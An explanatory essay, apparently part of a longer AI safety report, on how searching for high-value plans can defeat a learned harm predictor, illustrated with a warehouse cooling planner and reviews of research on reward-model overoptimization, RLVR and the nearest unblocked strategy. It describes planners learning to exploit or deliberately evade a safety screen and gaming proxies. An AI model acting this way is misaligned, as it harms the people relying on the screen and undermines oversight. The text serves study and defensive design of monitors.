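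Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a limit on KL divergence from the base policy can fail when errors in the measured reward are heavy-tailed. A new policy can stay within the limit by copying the base policy almost all the time and, on rare occasions, taking an action with an enormous measured reward. Suppose the chance that the base policy's reward exceeds x is 1/x³, so that it exceeds 1,000 once in a billion actions. A policy that exceeds 1,000 in 1% of its actions raises the average reward by more than 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.15, which is less than picking the better of two candidates produces. A policy that exceeds a million once in 100,000 actions also raises the average by more than 10, with a KL divergence of 0.0003. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the new policy's true benefit may be no greater than the base policy's.

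By the same mathematics, if a few undetected actions could do almost unlimited damage, a policy could greatly increase the expected damage while nearly always acting like the base policy. This can't happen if harm has a fairly low maximum. For example, if the only possible harm is that the food spoils, a KL divergence of 0.0003 can raise the probability of spoilage by at most about 1.2 percentage points.

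The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't prove that a planner will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to let both the reward and the KL divergence grow, but they think failure is likely when developers cap the divergence. A planner that maximizes savings would move towards the most damaging actions only if those actions also saved money.

They also prove that with light-tailed, independent errors, relaxing the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. The independence condition is hard to weaken. In one example, true utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the measure is exact except when utility lies between −1 and 1, where its error has a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of utility. Yet the candidates with very high scores come almost entirely from the middle band, so their utility is rarely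 above 1, however strict the selection.

To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for inputs with extreme scores found nothing that would give a large gain for a small KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring about reward models, but the tests covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, measured the scores rather than the errors, and did not include harm predictors.

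### Overoptimization of reward models

The best-known measurements of this effect, which predate most of the theory, come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers wanted to know how far a language model could optimize a reward model's score before its answers got worse. Human ratings were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

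They compared best-of-n selection with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model to raise the proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as optimization continued. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

- Best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

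The constants α and β depend on the method, the size of the proxy and its training data. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fit up to n = 60,000. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at about n = 1,400 and falls back to its starting level only at about n = 200 billion. The decline is slow because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

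Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also improved the gold scores. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same stage of optimization, so equal KL divergence does not mean equal search pressure across the two methods. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence that more capable planners are no more dangerous. They also warn that neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

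If the proxy's errors were normal and independent of the answers' true quality, the gold score would keep rising, so such errors cannot explain its fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Kwa and colleagues, whose own tests suggested light tails, think the errors probably depend on the answers' true quality.

### What later work confirmed and revised

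*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) found the same rise and fall on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where performance is measured by correct answers instead of a gold model's score. Accuracy first improved with N and then declined, while the reward model's score kept rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern on GSM8K for three versions of standard best-of-N selection.

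Huang and colleagues also showed that, leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of a better policy by at most C/N + √N × ε. C is larger when the base policy rarely produces the better policy's answers, and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base policy's answers. More search shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. In the worst case, the shortfall does grow in proportion to √N × ε.

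The second term also applies to a screened planner, because it requires only that selection make no candidate more than N times as likely. The expected size of the predictor's error on the chosen schedule is at most √N × ε. If ε is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.05, the expected risk of spoilage is at most 0.15 for N = 100 and 0.55 for N = 2,500. This bound needs only the average squared error on ordinary schedules, which is easier to estimate than the rate of undetected harm, but it soon becomes too weak to be useful as N grows.

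Both papers suggest that more computing time does not have to make results worse eventually. Each proposes a more cautious way of selecting answers, and neither method showed the decline on GSM8K. The damage comes from always taking the highest-scoring answer, and a planner could use the extra candidates differently.

According to Khalaf and colleagues, true quality may rise and then fall as n grows, but it may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, using small proxy models trained on a larger model's preferences. With some proxies, true quality rose and then fell, while others conflicted with the true reward from the start. In a separate simulation, a proxy was exact except for the top 5% of answers, which it ranked in the wrong order. With 50 candidates, at least one falls in that top 5% in 92% of cases, so even a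 small fault at the top soon largely determines which answer is chosen.

They also state a theorem that best-of-n has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but this is too general. Suppose the harmful schedules that pass the screen are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the ranking and those in the top 0.1%. The chance of choosing one rises from 40% with a single draw to 61% with three, falls to 5% with 50, and rises again to 63% with 1,000. Someone who tested this planner with 3 to 50 candidates would see the risk falling and might wrongly conclude that more search is safe.

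### What to measure before adding search

For a more capable planner, the number of candidates may badly understate the search pressure. Such a planner may revise promising schedules, or work out in advance which kinds save the most, and so propose schedules that the base policy rarely produces. If it proposes some schedules up to 1,000 times as often as the base policy does, then picks the best of 100, the bound becomes 100,000 × q. If it proposes schedules that the base policy would never produce, no bound of this kind exists. Anyone who relies on the bound therefore needs to know both N and the largest factor by which the planner raises the probability of any action.

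Using the bound also requires q, which is hard to measure when it is small. To keep the bound at 1% for N = 10,000, q can be at most 1 in a million. To show this with 95% confidence, the warehouse would have to test about 3 million schedules from the base policy, establish what each one actually did to the food, and find no undetected harm.

If q is too large or too uncertain for the bound to help, the warehouse would need to know how quickly average harm rises with savings, and how often the predictor badly underestimates harm among the schedules that save the most. It could test the risk more directly by running the planner at several values of N and measuring the true harm of the schedules it chose, although the trend might change beyond the largest N tested. If harms vary in size, the warehouse would also need to know the worst possible loss, because it might accept a 1% chance of losing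 one pallet of food but not a 1% chance of poisoning customers.

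## Why useful proposals and prediction errors may coincide

The wide-swing schedule offers a large saving, but the predictor greatly underestimates the spoilage it would cause. One such schedule could be bad luck, since any predictor is wrong somewhere. The two-part design has a deeper problem only if large savings and large underestimates tend to occur together. Five arguments suggest that they do, though each faces a serious objection. The experimental evidence mainly concerns the first argument, so most of the case rests on reasoning.

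### The familiar savings are already in use

The operators have run the warehouse for years, so if a schedule close to their usual settings cut the bill by 20% without spoiling food, one of them would probably have found it. Mild night cooling stays within the temperatures they have tried and saves only 6%. To save much more, the planner has to propose something they have never tried, such as the wide swing.

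This assumes that the operators were looking for savings. If the company judged them only on the condition of the food, they may have left cheap, safe settings unused on most days. The planner could then cut the bill by repeating their cheapest habits every night, and the predictor would have plenty of data on the planner's schedules.

### How far training moves a planner from familiar behaviour

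Language-model planners may work in much this way. The main evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained this way with their base models, using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If training taught new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model misses even with many attempts.

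The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. In one run, training raised the success rate for single attempts at the training problems from 9.9% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts from 67.2% to 64.3%. On 30 competition problems from AIME 2024, a base model with 7 billion parameters solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training mostly selects reasoning that the base model already produces. They suggest that a language model explores only texts close to those it already tends to write, because the number of possible texts is so large and most of the others are nonsense that earns no reward.

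Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that base models often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The benefit was less clear on two easier sets, and there was none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. A language model graded the reasoning, and the researchers checked some of its grades by hand. Yue and colleagues had read their base model's solutions to the six hardest AIME 2024 problems it solved, and found at least one sound solution for five of them. Lucky guesses may therefore explain some, but probably not all,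 of the base models' gains at large numbers of attempts.

Other results fall between these positions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that the trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, though losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), trained models kept about 93 to 99% of the problems that their base models could solve, but lost more problems than they gained. On leg-counting puzzles, one trained model solved 28% with a single attempt, while its base model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model solved 30% and the base model 40%. In a smaller test in *What Broke & Why* (2026), 20 of 30 problems were solved within 64 attempts before training and 19 after.

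*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) attributes the disagreement to timing, because early training can narrow the range of solvable problems and prolonged training can widen it. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) claims that training created new behaviour on visual and spatial tasks for which the base model had no valid solutions. Such claims are hard to establish from samples, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

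Agents that gather information over several steps are more like the warehouse planner, and Yue and colleagues thought that training might teach them more. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model with a search tool on 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts at each question, the trained agent solved 81 and the base agent 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the base agent missed, and missed one that the base agent solved. This difference could be due to chance, because six changes would split at least this unevenly 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

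About 84% of the trained agent's search sequences never appeared among the base agent's attempts at the same question. But the base agent produced about 40 different sequences in 64 attempts, so a second batch of its own attempts would probably also contain many sequences missing from the first. Zhai and colleagues think that training shifted the agent towards strategies it already had.

Developers can train a model to go beyond its familiar methods. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first trained models on a teacher's worked solutions to a few problems at or just beyond the edge of their ability, then continued with reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the new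 methods came from the teacher, this result doesn't show what search alone can do. *ExTra* (2026) gives extra reward to correct answers that differ from the model's earlier ones, and *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues that training should deliberately seek new behaviour. Planners trained in these ways may rely less on familiar actions.

The largest model in the experiments by Yue, Wen, Zhai, Cai and their colleagues had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to leading commercial systems. The experiments also measure novelty relative to the base model, but the warehouse case depends on novelty relative to the harm predictor. A language model might readily propose a temperature swing because its training text described similar tricks in other buildings, even though the predictor's logs contain no examples of them.

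A planner can also cause trouble without coming up with new proposals. If the base model proposes a schedule once in 256 attempts and training makes it the standard proposal, the earlier bound on undetected harm grows at least 256-fold.

### Predictors err more on unfamiliar actions

Suppose the growth rate of bacteria doubles with every 2 °C rise. Compared with a steady 3 °C, they grow four times as fast at 7 °C and a quarter as fast at −1 °C. In a store that spends half the day at each extreme, the average growth rate is therefore slightly more than twice the rate at a steady 3 °C. Over several days the difference becomes large, because doubling the rate squares the factor by which the bacteria multiply.

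The operators' records cover only 2 to 4 °C, and in that range a straight line fits the growth curve to within about 6%. The straight line predicts the same growth for the swing as for a steady 3 °C, because it depends only on the average temperature. The line and the curve are therefore hard to tell apart on familiar schedules, but their predictions for the swing differ by a factor of two.

A predictor that has learned the right causal rule would not have this problem. If it adds up growth hour by hour along the true curve, it can reject the swing without having seen one. Scientist AI aims at something like this. It would weigh several causal theories and could keep considering the curved rule even when the line fits the data slightly better. But a rule that holds between 2 and 4 °C may fail outside that range. Freezing at −1 °C damages some food, and some bacteria that barely grow at 4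 °C may thrive at 7 °C.

A cautious predictor could instead treat every unfamiliar schedule as dangerous, so its errors would be false alarms. Like the stricter threshold for uncertain estimates, this works only if the predictor can detect that the schedule is unfamiliar. If it receives only daily averages, it can't distinguish the wide temperature swing from an ordinary day at 3 °C.

Larger errors on unfamiliar actions are enough for the argument, even if the predictor doesn't tend to underestimate their harm, because the screen is more likely to pass candidates whose harm is underestimated. In the earlier case A, doubling the standard deviation of the errors raises the harmful share of passing candidates from one in six to 27%. If the most valuable candidates are also the least familiar, the predictor will make larger errors on them, and a larger share of those that pass will be harmful.

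### Large benefits come with large side effects

Most of the warehouse's electricity goes into cooling. Beyond some point, the planner can save more only by cooling less or at worse times, and both put food at risk. Success and risk may also rise together in other tasks, because an action that changes a lot has more chances to do both good and damage.

In some tasks, though, the safer action is also the more effective one. Ice on the cooling coils makes the compressors work harder and cool less, so defrosting at the right time cuts the energy bill and keeps the food colder. A planner that found mainly improvements like this would make the store safer as it lowered the bill.

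The model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) can accommodate both cases. An agent can improve everything at once while some resources are idle, but once all of them are in use, it can improve one thing only by making another worse. Savings and safety may therefore rise together at first and conflict later, so in a test with little search, the planner's best proposals could appear to be its safest.

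This argument concerns true harm, not prediction error, and a perfect predictor would block every dangerous schedule. But when the predictor makes ordinary noisy errors, the link between harm and value is enough to lead the planner to dangerous schedules that the predictor misses, as in case B.

### What happens to attributes that nobody measures

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a theorem about trade-offs. They describe the world by L attributes that a person cares about, such as low costs and fresh food. More of any attribute makes the person better off but uses up limited resources. The person gives an agent an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the agent increases the objective's value as far as the resources allow.

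If the world then settles into a stable state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. This would score higher on the agent's objective, so the original state could not have been its best.

A second theorem gives conditions under which this leaves the person worse off. The main condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. At least one attribute missing from the objective must also be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually drives the person's utility below any given level. Without the main condition, at least one incomplete objective does not have this result.

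A small example shows how the decline happens. Let x be the savings and y the condition of the food, on invented scales that allow negative values. The limit on resources is eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2, and the company's utility is x + y. The warehouse starts at x = −1 and y = 0.49, with a utility of −0.51. At first, an agent told only to raise x also raises utility, which peaks at 0 when x and y are both 0. But the agent keeps raising x, and by the time y has fallen to −5, x has risen only to 0.69 and utility is −4.31. The agent still has a reason to let the food get worse, though almost no further savings are possible.

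The theorems apply to an objective that an agent maximizes, but a similar exchange can happen under a screen. If the specification covers only the average temperature, as in the earlier example, the planner can save money by letting an unmentioned attribute, the evening peak, rise. The theorems do not cover a predictor that considers the peak but estimates its effect badly.

The assumptions are strong. Every attribute must compete for the same resources, but a real planner may not be able to save money by making some unmeasured attributes worse. The agent must also optimize fully, but a planner that compares 100 schedules may stop far short of any extreme.

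Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the problem disappears if the agent must leave every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, because improvements in a suitably chosen objective are then real improvements. This is hard to arrange for attributes that nobody has listed. A person can also help by regularly updating the objective to include the attributes that matter most at the time, provided the agent changes the world slowly and wastes nothing.

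### Harm records leave out what people avoided

The operators avoided settings that they expected to spoil food, so their logs contain few examples of spoilage. Exceptions made only when the risk was low can be worse than missing data. Suppose the operators let the store warm to 7 °C on 20 days, always when it held only sealed drinks, and nothing spoiled. If the logs don't list the store's contents, the predictor will learn that 7 °C is both cheap and safe.

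In this example, the records lead the predictor to underestimate harm, not just to make larger errors. These underestimates may also be more common for actions that save money. When people leave an easy, money-saving action untried, it is often because they expect it to cause damage, so the actions missing from the records may include many that would be both profitable and harmful.

Written knowledge can fill some of these gaps, but it doesn't cover hazards that nobody has noticed. Laboratories spoil food on purpose to learn what happens at temperatures such as 7 °C, and food-safety manuals explain the results. A predictor trained on such texts could learn about a hazard that never occurred in this warehouse, but it would still have to apply a general warning to a particular schedule. Advice to keep food below 5 °C does not give the probability of spoilage for a store that spends three hours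 a day above that temperature.

Once the system is running, selection also works in the opposite direction. If the predictor wrongly passes a schedule, the food spoils and the logs record data that can correct the mistake, but if it wrongly blocks one, nobody runs the schedule and the mistake can persist. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a similar problem for an agent that reasons about its own options. If the agent wrongly judges an action to be poor, it doesn't take it, and so may never get the feedback that would correct the judgment. Over time, the remaining errors should tend to be false alarms, provided the company notices each failure and can survive it.

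### One model behind both estimates

Suppose the planner and the predictor use the same simulation of the store, and the simulation omits that workers keep the loading doors open every morning, so it predicts that the store will stay cold for hours with the compressors off. The planner then overestimates the saving, because the compressors will have to work harder later, and the predictor underestimates spoilage. Because the planner ranks schedules by estimated savings, it favours those for which the missing fact matters most.

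The optimizer's curse thus carries over from savings to harm. Suppose the errors are jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.5 between overestimated savings and underestimated harm. If the planner picks the schedule with the highest estimated savings out of ten equally good ones, its savings are overestimated by 1.54 standard deviations on average, and its harm is underestimated by 0.77. This happens even before the screen selects for underestimates, and even if true savings and true harm are unrelated.

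Wang and colleagues identify two ways a model's design can contribute to the overlap between useful proposals and prediction errors. A model trained to predict only what matters for the task may omit facts that matter for safety, since two situations can offer the same reward but differ in danger. When a system both predicts the future and chooses or scores actions, shared representations and data can cause common-mode failure, where one fault affects several parts at once. They add that a model used to evaluate another system is useful evidence only if it is sufficiently independent of that system.

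Training the two models separately reduces the overlap but, like adding a second harm predictor, does little about mistakes that both models learn from the same kind of records. A harm predictor trained on food inspections, or on data from sensors near the doors, would help more. Some shared errors are harmless. If both models have the wrong price for electricity at night, the planner misjudges the savings, but the error doesn't affect the spoilage estimate.

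### Which arguments need each other, and how to test them

The arguments about unfamiliar actions depend on each other, because these actions pose a special danger only if the planner proposes them and the predictor is wrong about them. Selective records can explain why the predictor underestimates the harm of certain actions, but the planner will seek those actions out only if they are also among the most valuable.

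Two of the arguments could each be enough on their own. If harm rises with value, ordinary noise in the predictor is enough for it to pass a growing share of harmful actions as the savings increase. If the planner and predictor share mistakes about the store, selecting actions for high estimated savings directly favours those whose harm is underestimated. These seem the hardest possibilities to rule out, because neither requires the planner to do anything new. Evidence that language models mostly reselect familiar behaviour would therefore not be enough to dismiss the problem.

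To show that the correlation is absent, the warehouse would have to measure true harm at different levels of estimated savings. It could run the planner as usual, keep the schedules that pass the screen, and group them by estimated savings. It could then test a random sample from each group on real food in a small chamber and count the bacteria. If the average prediction error is the same in every group, the predictor does not underestimate harm more as savings rise. The warehouse should also check that the share of harmful schedules stays level, since larger errors on some schedules can raise that share without changing the average error.

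The warehouse should run most of its tests on the group of schedules with the largest savings, because the planner will choose from that group. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the schedules in that group spoil food, the warehouse would need to try about 300 of them without spoiling a batch.

The same trials could reveal mistakes that the planner and predictor share if the warehouse also measured the electricity used. If the schedules that save less than forecast also leave more bacteria than forecast, the planner and predictor are probably wrong about the same fact. If the trials find no problem, that result would apply only to the planner, the predictor and the range of savings tested. If a better planner finds schedules that save 30%, when the old planner's best saved 22%, the warehouse would have to test those schedules too.

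## Search, learned exploitation and deliberate evasion

Suppose the warehouse's trials show that a quarter of its most profitable schedules spoil food, although the screen passed every one of them. The figure does not reveal how those schedules got through, and the right repair depends on the cause. There are four possibilities:

- **Chance error:** The predictor makes random mistakes, and the planner's ranking has nothing to do with them. Case A was like this.
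- **Indifferent search:** The planner ranks schedules by savings and knows nothing about the predictor, but large savings tend to come with harm, or with underestimates of harm, as in cases B and C.
- **Learned exploitation:** Developers train the planner on the screen's verdicts, for instance by giving no reward for a blocked schedule. The planner acquires habits that get schedules approved, whether or not the food stays safe.
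- **Deliberate evasion:** The planner contains a model of the predictor and uses it to choose schedules that will pass despite their harm.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes a similar distinction for "helpers", which are models that train or check a main system. It argues that the main system is more likely to exploit a helper that supplies its training signal, and less likely to do so if it pursues a goal largely independent of the helper's output. Exploitation is also more likely if the main system has situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. The risk also depends on the main system's ability, including the computing power it can use.

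### Telling the four apart

Developers could vary the number of candidates, the predictor, or whether the planner's training included the screen, one at a time. The expected effect of each change can be worked out from the model behind case B. Suppose the planner can produce any number of schedules with v = 4, a very large saving. The screen passes about 1 in 44 of them, and 68% of those that pass are harmful. If none passes, the agent uses the operators' usual settings, which are harmless. Suppose also that the replacement predictor is as accurate as the old one but makes errors independently of it.

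The table shows the share of decisions that end in harm. The first row uses case A.

| Cause | Information the planner uses | 20 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 20 candidates, new predictor | 20 candidates, no screen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance error | Savings, unrelated to harm | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Indifferent search | Savings, linked to harm | 25% | 68% | 25% | 25% |
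| Learned exploitation | Savings and past verdicts | 68% | 68% | 38% | 25% |
| Deliberate evasion | Savings and a model of the predictor | 68% | 68% | 38%, or 68% if it learns of the change | 25 to 68% |

With 20 candidates, the indifferent search has a 37% chance of finding a schedule that passes. With 1,000, it almost always finds one, so the failure rate rises from 25% to 68%. If longer searches also found larger savings, the rate would keep rising, because 87% of the passing schedules at v = 6 are harmful. Replacing the predictor doesn't change the failure rate, because the planner had never adapted to the old one.

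The row for learned exploitation assumes that training made all the passing schedules more likely by the same factor. The planner's first proposal then passes, and 68% of its proposals are harmful. An indifferent search reaches the same figure if it runs long enough, so in this example training on the verdicts only removes the delay that the screen imposed. Real training could do more damage, because harmful schedules that pass may be easier to learn than harmless ones, for example if they all share an ordinary daily average.

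A new predictor blocks many of the trained planner's schedules, and the failure rate drops to 38%, which is the clearest sign of learned exploitation. The rate stays above 25% because nearly every batch of 20 now contains a schedule that both predictors would pass. Leaving the screen out of training turns the planner back into an indifferent search, but the planner then never learns to avoid the schedules that the predictor rightly blocks, so it wastes most of its proposals. Training the planner and the guardrail together, as Bengio suggests, could also work, because exploits learned against an earlier version of the guardrail stop working as it improves.

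A planner that models the predictor may adjust to a new one without retraining. Leaving the screen out of training removes one source of information about the predictor, but the planner may have others. The last row also assumes the planner's only goal is the savings. If spoiling the food were a goal, the failure rate could approach 100%.

The replacement test works only if the two predictors make different mistakes. If both rely on the daily average, learned exploitation will look like indifferent search. A steady failure rate does not rule out deliberate evasion either, because a planner with information about the test could use it when choosing plans.

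### Which forms of Goodhart's law need an adversary

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four forms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes.

Regressional Goodhart comes from the ordinary difference between the measure, or proxy, and the goal. Cases A and B contain only this form.

In extremal Goodhart, the relation between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. The wide swing is an example, because the daily average predicts spoilage poorly outside the familiar range.

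Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Optimizing against it produces longer answers that are no better. A similar error could occur in the warehouse if its records showed that the compressors ran least on cold days, when food also rarely spoiled. A predictor without weather data might then predict less harm whenever the compressors ran less. The planner could switch them off for half of a July day, which would save a lot of money and lower the predicted harm while the food warmed up.

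Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that tries to game the proxy. Gao and colleagues studied models that could not do this, and they warn that their scaling laws may break down for models that can.

The first three forms can occur without an adversary, and an indifferent search can run into all of them. It ranks schedules by savings alone, so extremal and causal errors become more frequent among its choices only if the schedules that trigger them also save money, as the wide swing and the July shutdown do.

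Learned exploitation is harder to classify. Training optimizes the proxy by rewarding approval, but the trained planner need not represent the predictor or try to deceive it. In practice, its failures resemble adversarial ones because they match the errors of one particular predictor.

An indifferent search can also produce an adversary. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a search over a space rich enough to contain agents may find a solution that is itself an optimizer with a different aim, and would have an incentive to look aligned. A list of hourly temperatures is too simple to be an optimizer. The concern is more realistic if the planner can propose whole control programs, since the program that saves the most might do its own planning.

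### The nearest unblocked strategy

If the company discovers the wide swing and bans it, the planner is unlikely to return to a steady 3 °C. If the ban covers only that exact schedule, the planner can swing from −1 to 6.9 °C instead, which saves almost as much and is almost as dangerous. If the ban covers every temperature above 6 °C, the planner may swing between 0 and 6 °C. Assuming, as before, that the bacterial growth rate doubles with every 2 °C, the bacteria would then grow about 1.6 times as fast as at a steady 3 °C, compared with 2.1 times under the original swing.

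Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, calls such a substitute the nearest unblocked strategy. A ban removes the top option but leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged. If similar schedules save similar amounts, the next option will probably be similar to the banned one. This can happen even if the planner has no information about the ban or the company's reason for it.

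Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates the pattern with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. The AI does useful chores until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and the AI moves on to cocaine, then to a new drug that isn't on any list, then to paying humans to administer heroin. After each patch, the AI seems to behave well until its range of options grows again.

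The article names three conditions for the problem. The system must search for whatever meets some criterion, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list the relevant options close to a banned one, and the designers must be unable to state exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, since anyone can check whether another square does the same job as the centre. Chess fails the third, because the rules define a win exactly. A weak early chess program might still have shown the pattern. If it kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some odd reason, forbidding that might have made it move the queen to the left edge for the same reason.

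The warehouse planner meets the first two conditions, so whether it can switch to a similar harmful schedule depends largely on the predictor. If the predictor has learned the right rule for bacterial growth, it blocks the wide swing and all the harmful schedules near it, leaving the planner no close substitute. If it has only memorized one labelled example of the swing, it works like a narrow ban. After an incident, the company should therefore check whether the retrained predictor also gives high harm estimates for narrower swings, shorter swings and swings at other times of day.

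In each round of patching, the company blocks the failures it has noticed, so the ones that remain are increasingly those it tends to miss. This is a slow form of learned exploitation, with patches taking the place of training.

Arbital's article recommends that an AI work within approved categories of action instead of choosing from everything that nobody has banned. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed with the reasoning in a comment, but he thought the whole approach of maximizing something while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties looked "totally doomed", so he did not expect sensible people to build such systems. Yudkowsky suspected that their real disagreement was about whether advanced systems will take the maximum of anything over a rich space. The two-part design does take such a maximum, so anyone defending it has to argue that a learned predictor generalizes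 in a way that a list of penalties does not.

### A behavioural sign of intention

Bengio and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical sign of intention: "reliably producing an outcome that unaimed behavior would reach only with vanishing probability". They compare such an outcome to a needle in a haystack, which a search can find reliably only if it has a signal that it is getting closer. Their safety argument for the Scientist AI predictor relies partly on keeping any such signal about real-world consequences out of the predictor's training.

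They illustrate the scale with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that serious harm to 100 users would require the guardrail to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1 in 100 predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The figure is only illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence.

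A search aimed only at value can show this sign with respect to harm if value happens to indicate how close a schedule is to harm. In the earlier best-of-N example, 1 in 10,000 of the base policy's schedules was harmful and passed the screen, and in the worst case those schedules also saved the most. An agent that picked at random among the passing schedules would spoil food in about 1 decision in 10,000, and the probability of it doing so seven days in a row would be about 10⁻²⁸. A planner that compared 100,000 schedules a day would spoil food on all seven days with a probability above 99.9%. The planner reliably reaches an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach, even though it has no information about spoilage or the predictor.

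The sign therefore shows that something is selecting for the outcome, or for something that comes with it. The company could find out which by changing the payoffs. If it paid a flat price for electricity, cooling at night would save nothing, so a planner selecting for savings would drop the wide swing, while one selecting for spoilage would keep it. The company could also offer a harmless schedule that saves slightly more than the swing and see which one the planner chooses.

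The chatbot figures also change once a planner chooses the replies. Suppose it picks whatever keeps users talking longest, and replies that make users more dependent do this best. It would then favour such replies at every turn and with every user, without any long-term plan to harm them. One general mistake by the guardrail, such as rating growing dependence as harmless, could have the same effect as 10,000 separate errors. If 1 in 100 predictors made that mistake, the relevant share would be 1 in 100. This does not contradict the 2026 paper, which does not cover the safety of agentic systems built around the predictor. But we can infer little from the rarity of coordinated deception about how often a planner with no aim to harm will select replies that combine a predictor's unintended errors.

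### The dispute over evaluating plans

Alignment researchers disagree about whether an agent should search for highly rated plans at all. One camp objects to designs in which an actor proposes plans and aims for a high score from a grader. An overrated plan can score as well as a good one, so the actor has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes. Searching over every possible plan makes the optimizer's curse as severe as it can be, and a Bayesian correction may not help, because the search will also find the flaws in the prior. These researchers also think it unwise to build a system in which one part works to fool another.

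They would prefer an agent that cares about the outcome itself. A warehouse manager who only wants good inspection reports, for example, has a reason to exploit flaws in the inspections. A manager who wants the food to be fresh sees her own errors of judgment as a danger, because they could lead her to approve a schedule that ruins it. She can still be wrong, but she doesn't look for plans that would fool her, and she considers a few sensible options rather than every schedule the equipment allows.

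The strongest reply is that this moves the difficulty to an earlier stage, because the process of giving the agent its values can go slightly wrong. Training might produce a manager who wants the food cold instead of fresh. She would then freeze the lettuce, using her skill at planning for the wrong aim. Considering only a few plans doesn't prevent this by itself, since something must have selected those plans. A grader also only has to be good enough that this particular actor cannot exploit its remaining errors.

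The first camp answers that slightly wrong values often do little damage, as people's lives show, whereas one badly overrated plan can ruin an exhaustive search. It adds that a grader introduces a second source of error, on top of the difficulty of training the actor. The critics respond that the size of the errors matters more than the number of sources. Neither side has measured the errors, so the general question remains open.

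Each side is partly right about a planner that optimizes only for the task. The objection to graders applies to the savings estimate, which the planner maximizes, and to learned exploitation, where training rewards approval. It applies much less to the harm predictor in an indifferent search, because fooling the predictor does not in itself improve a plan's score. If a harmless schedule saves a cent more than the wide swing, the planner chooses the harmless one.

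But the indifferent planner also lacks the caution of the second manager, who would hesitate over an untried schedule because she cares what happens to the food. The planner neither seeks nor avoids the predictor's blind spots, so only the predictor or limits on the search can prevent harm.

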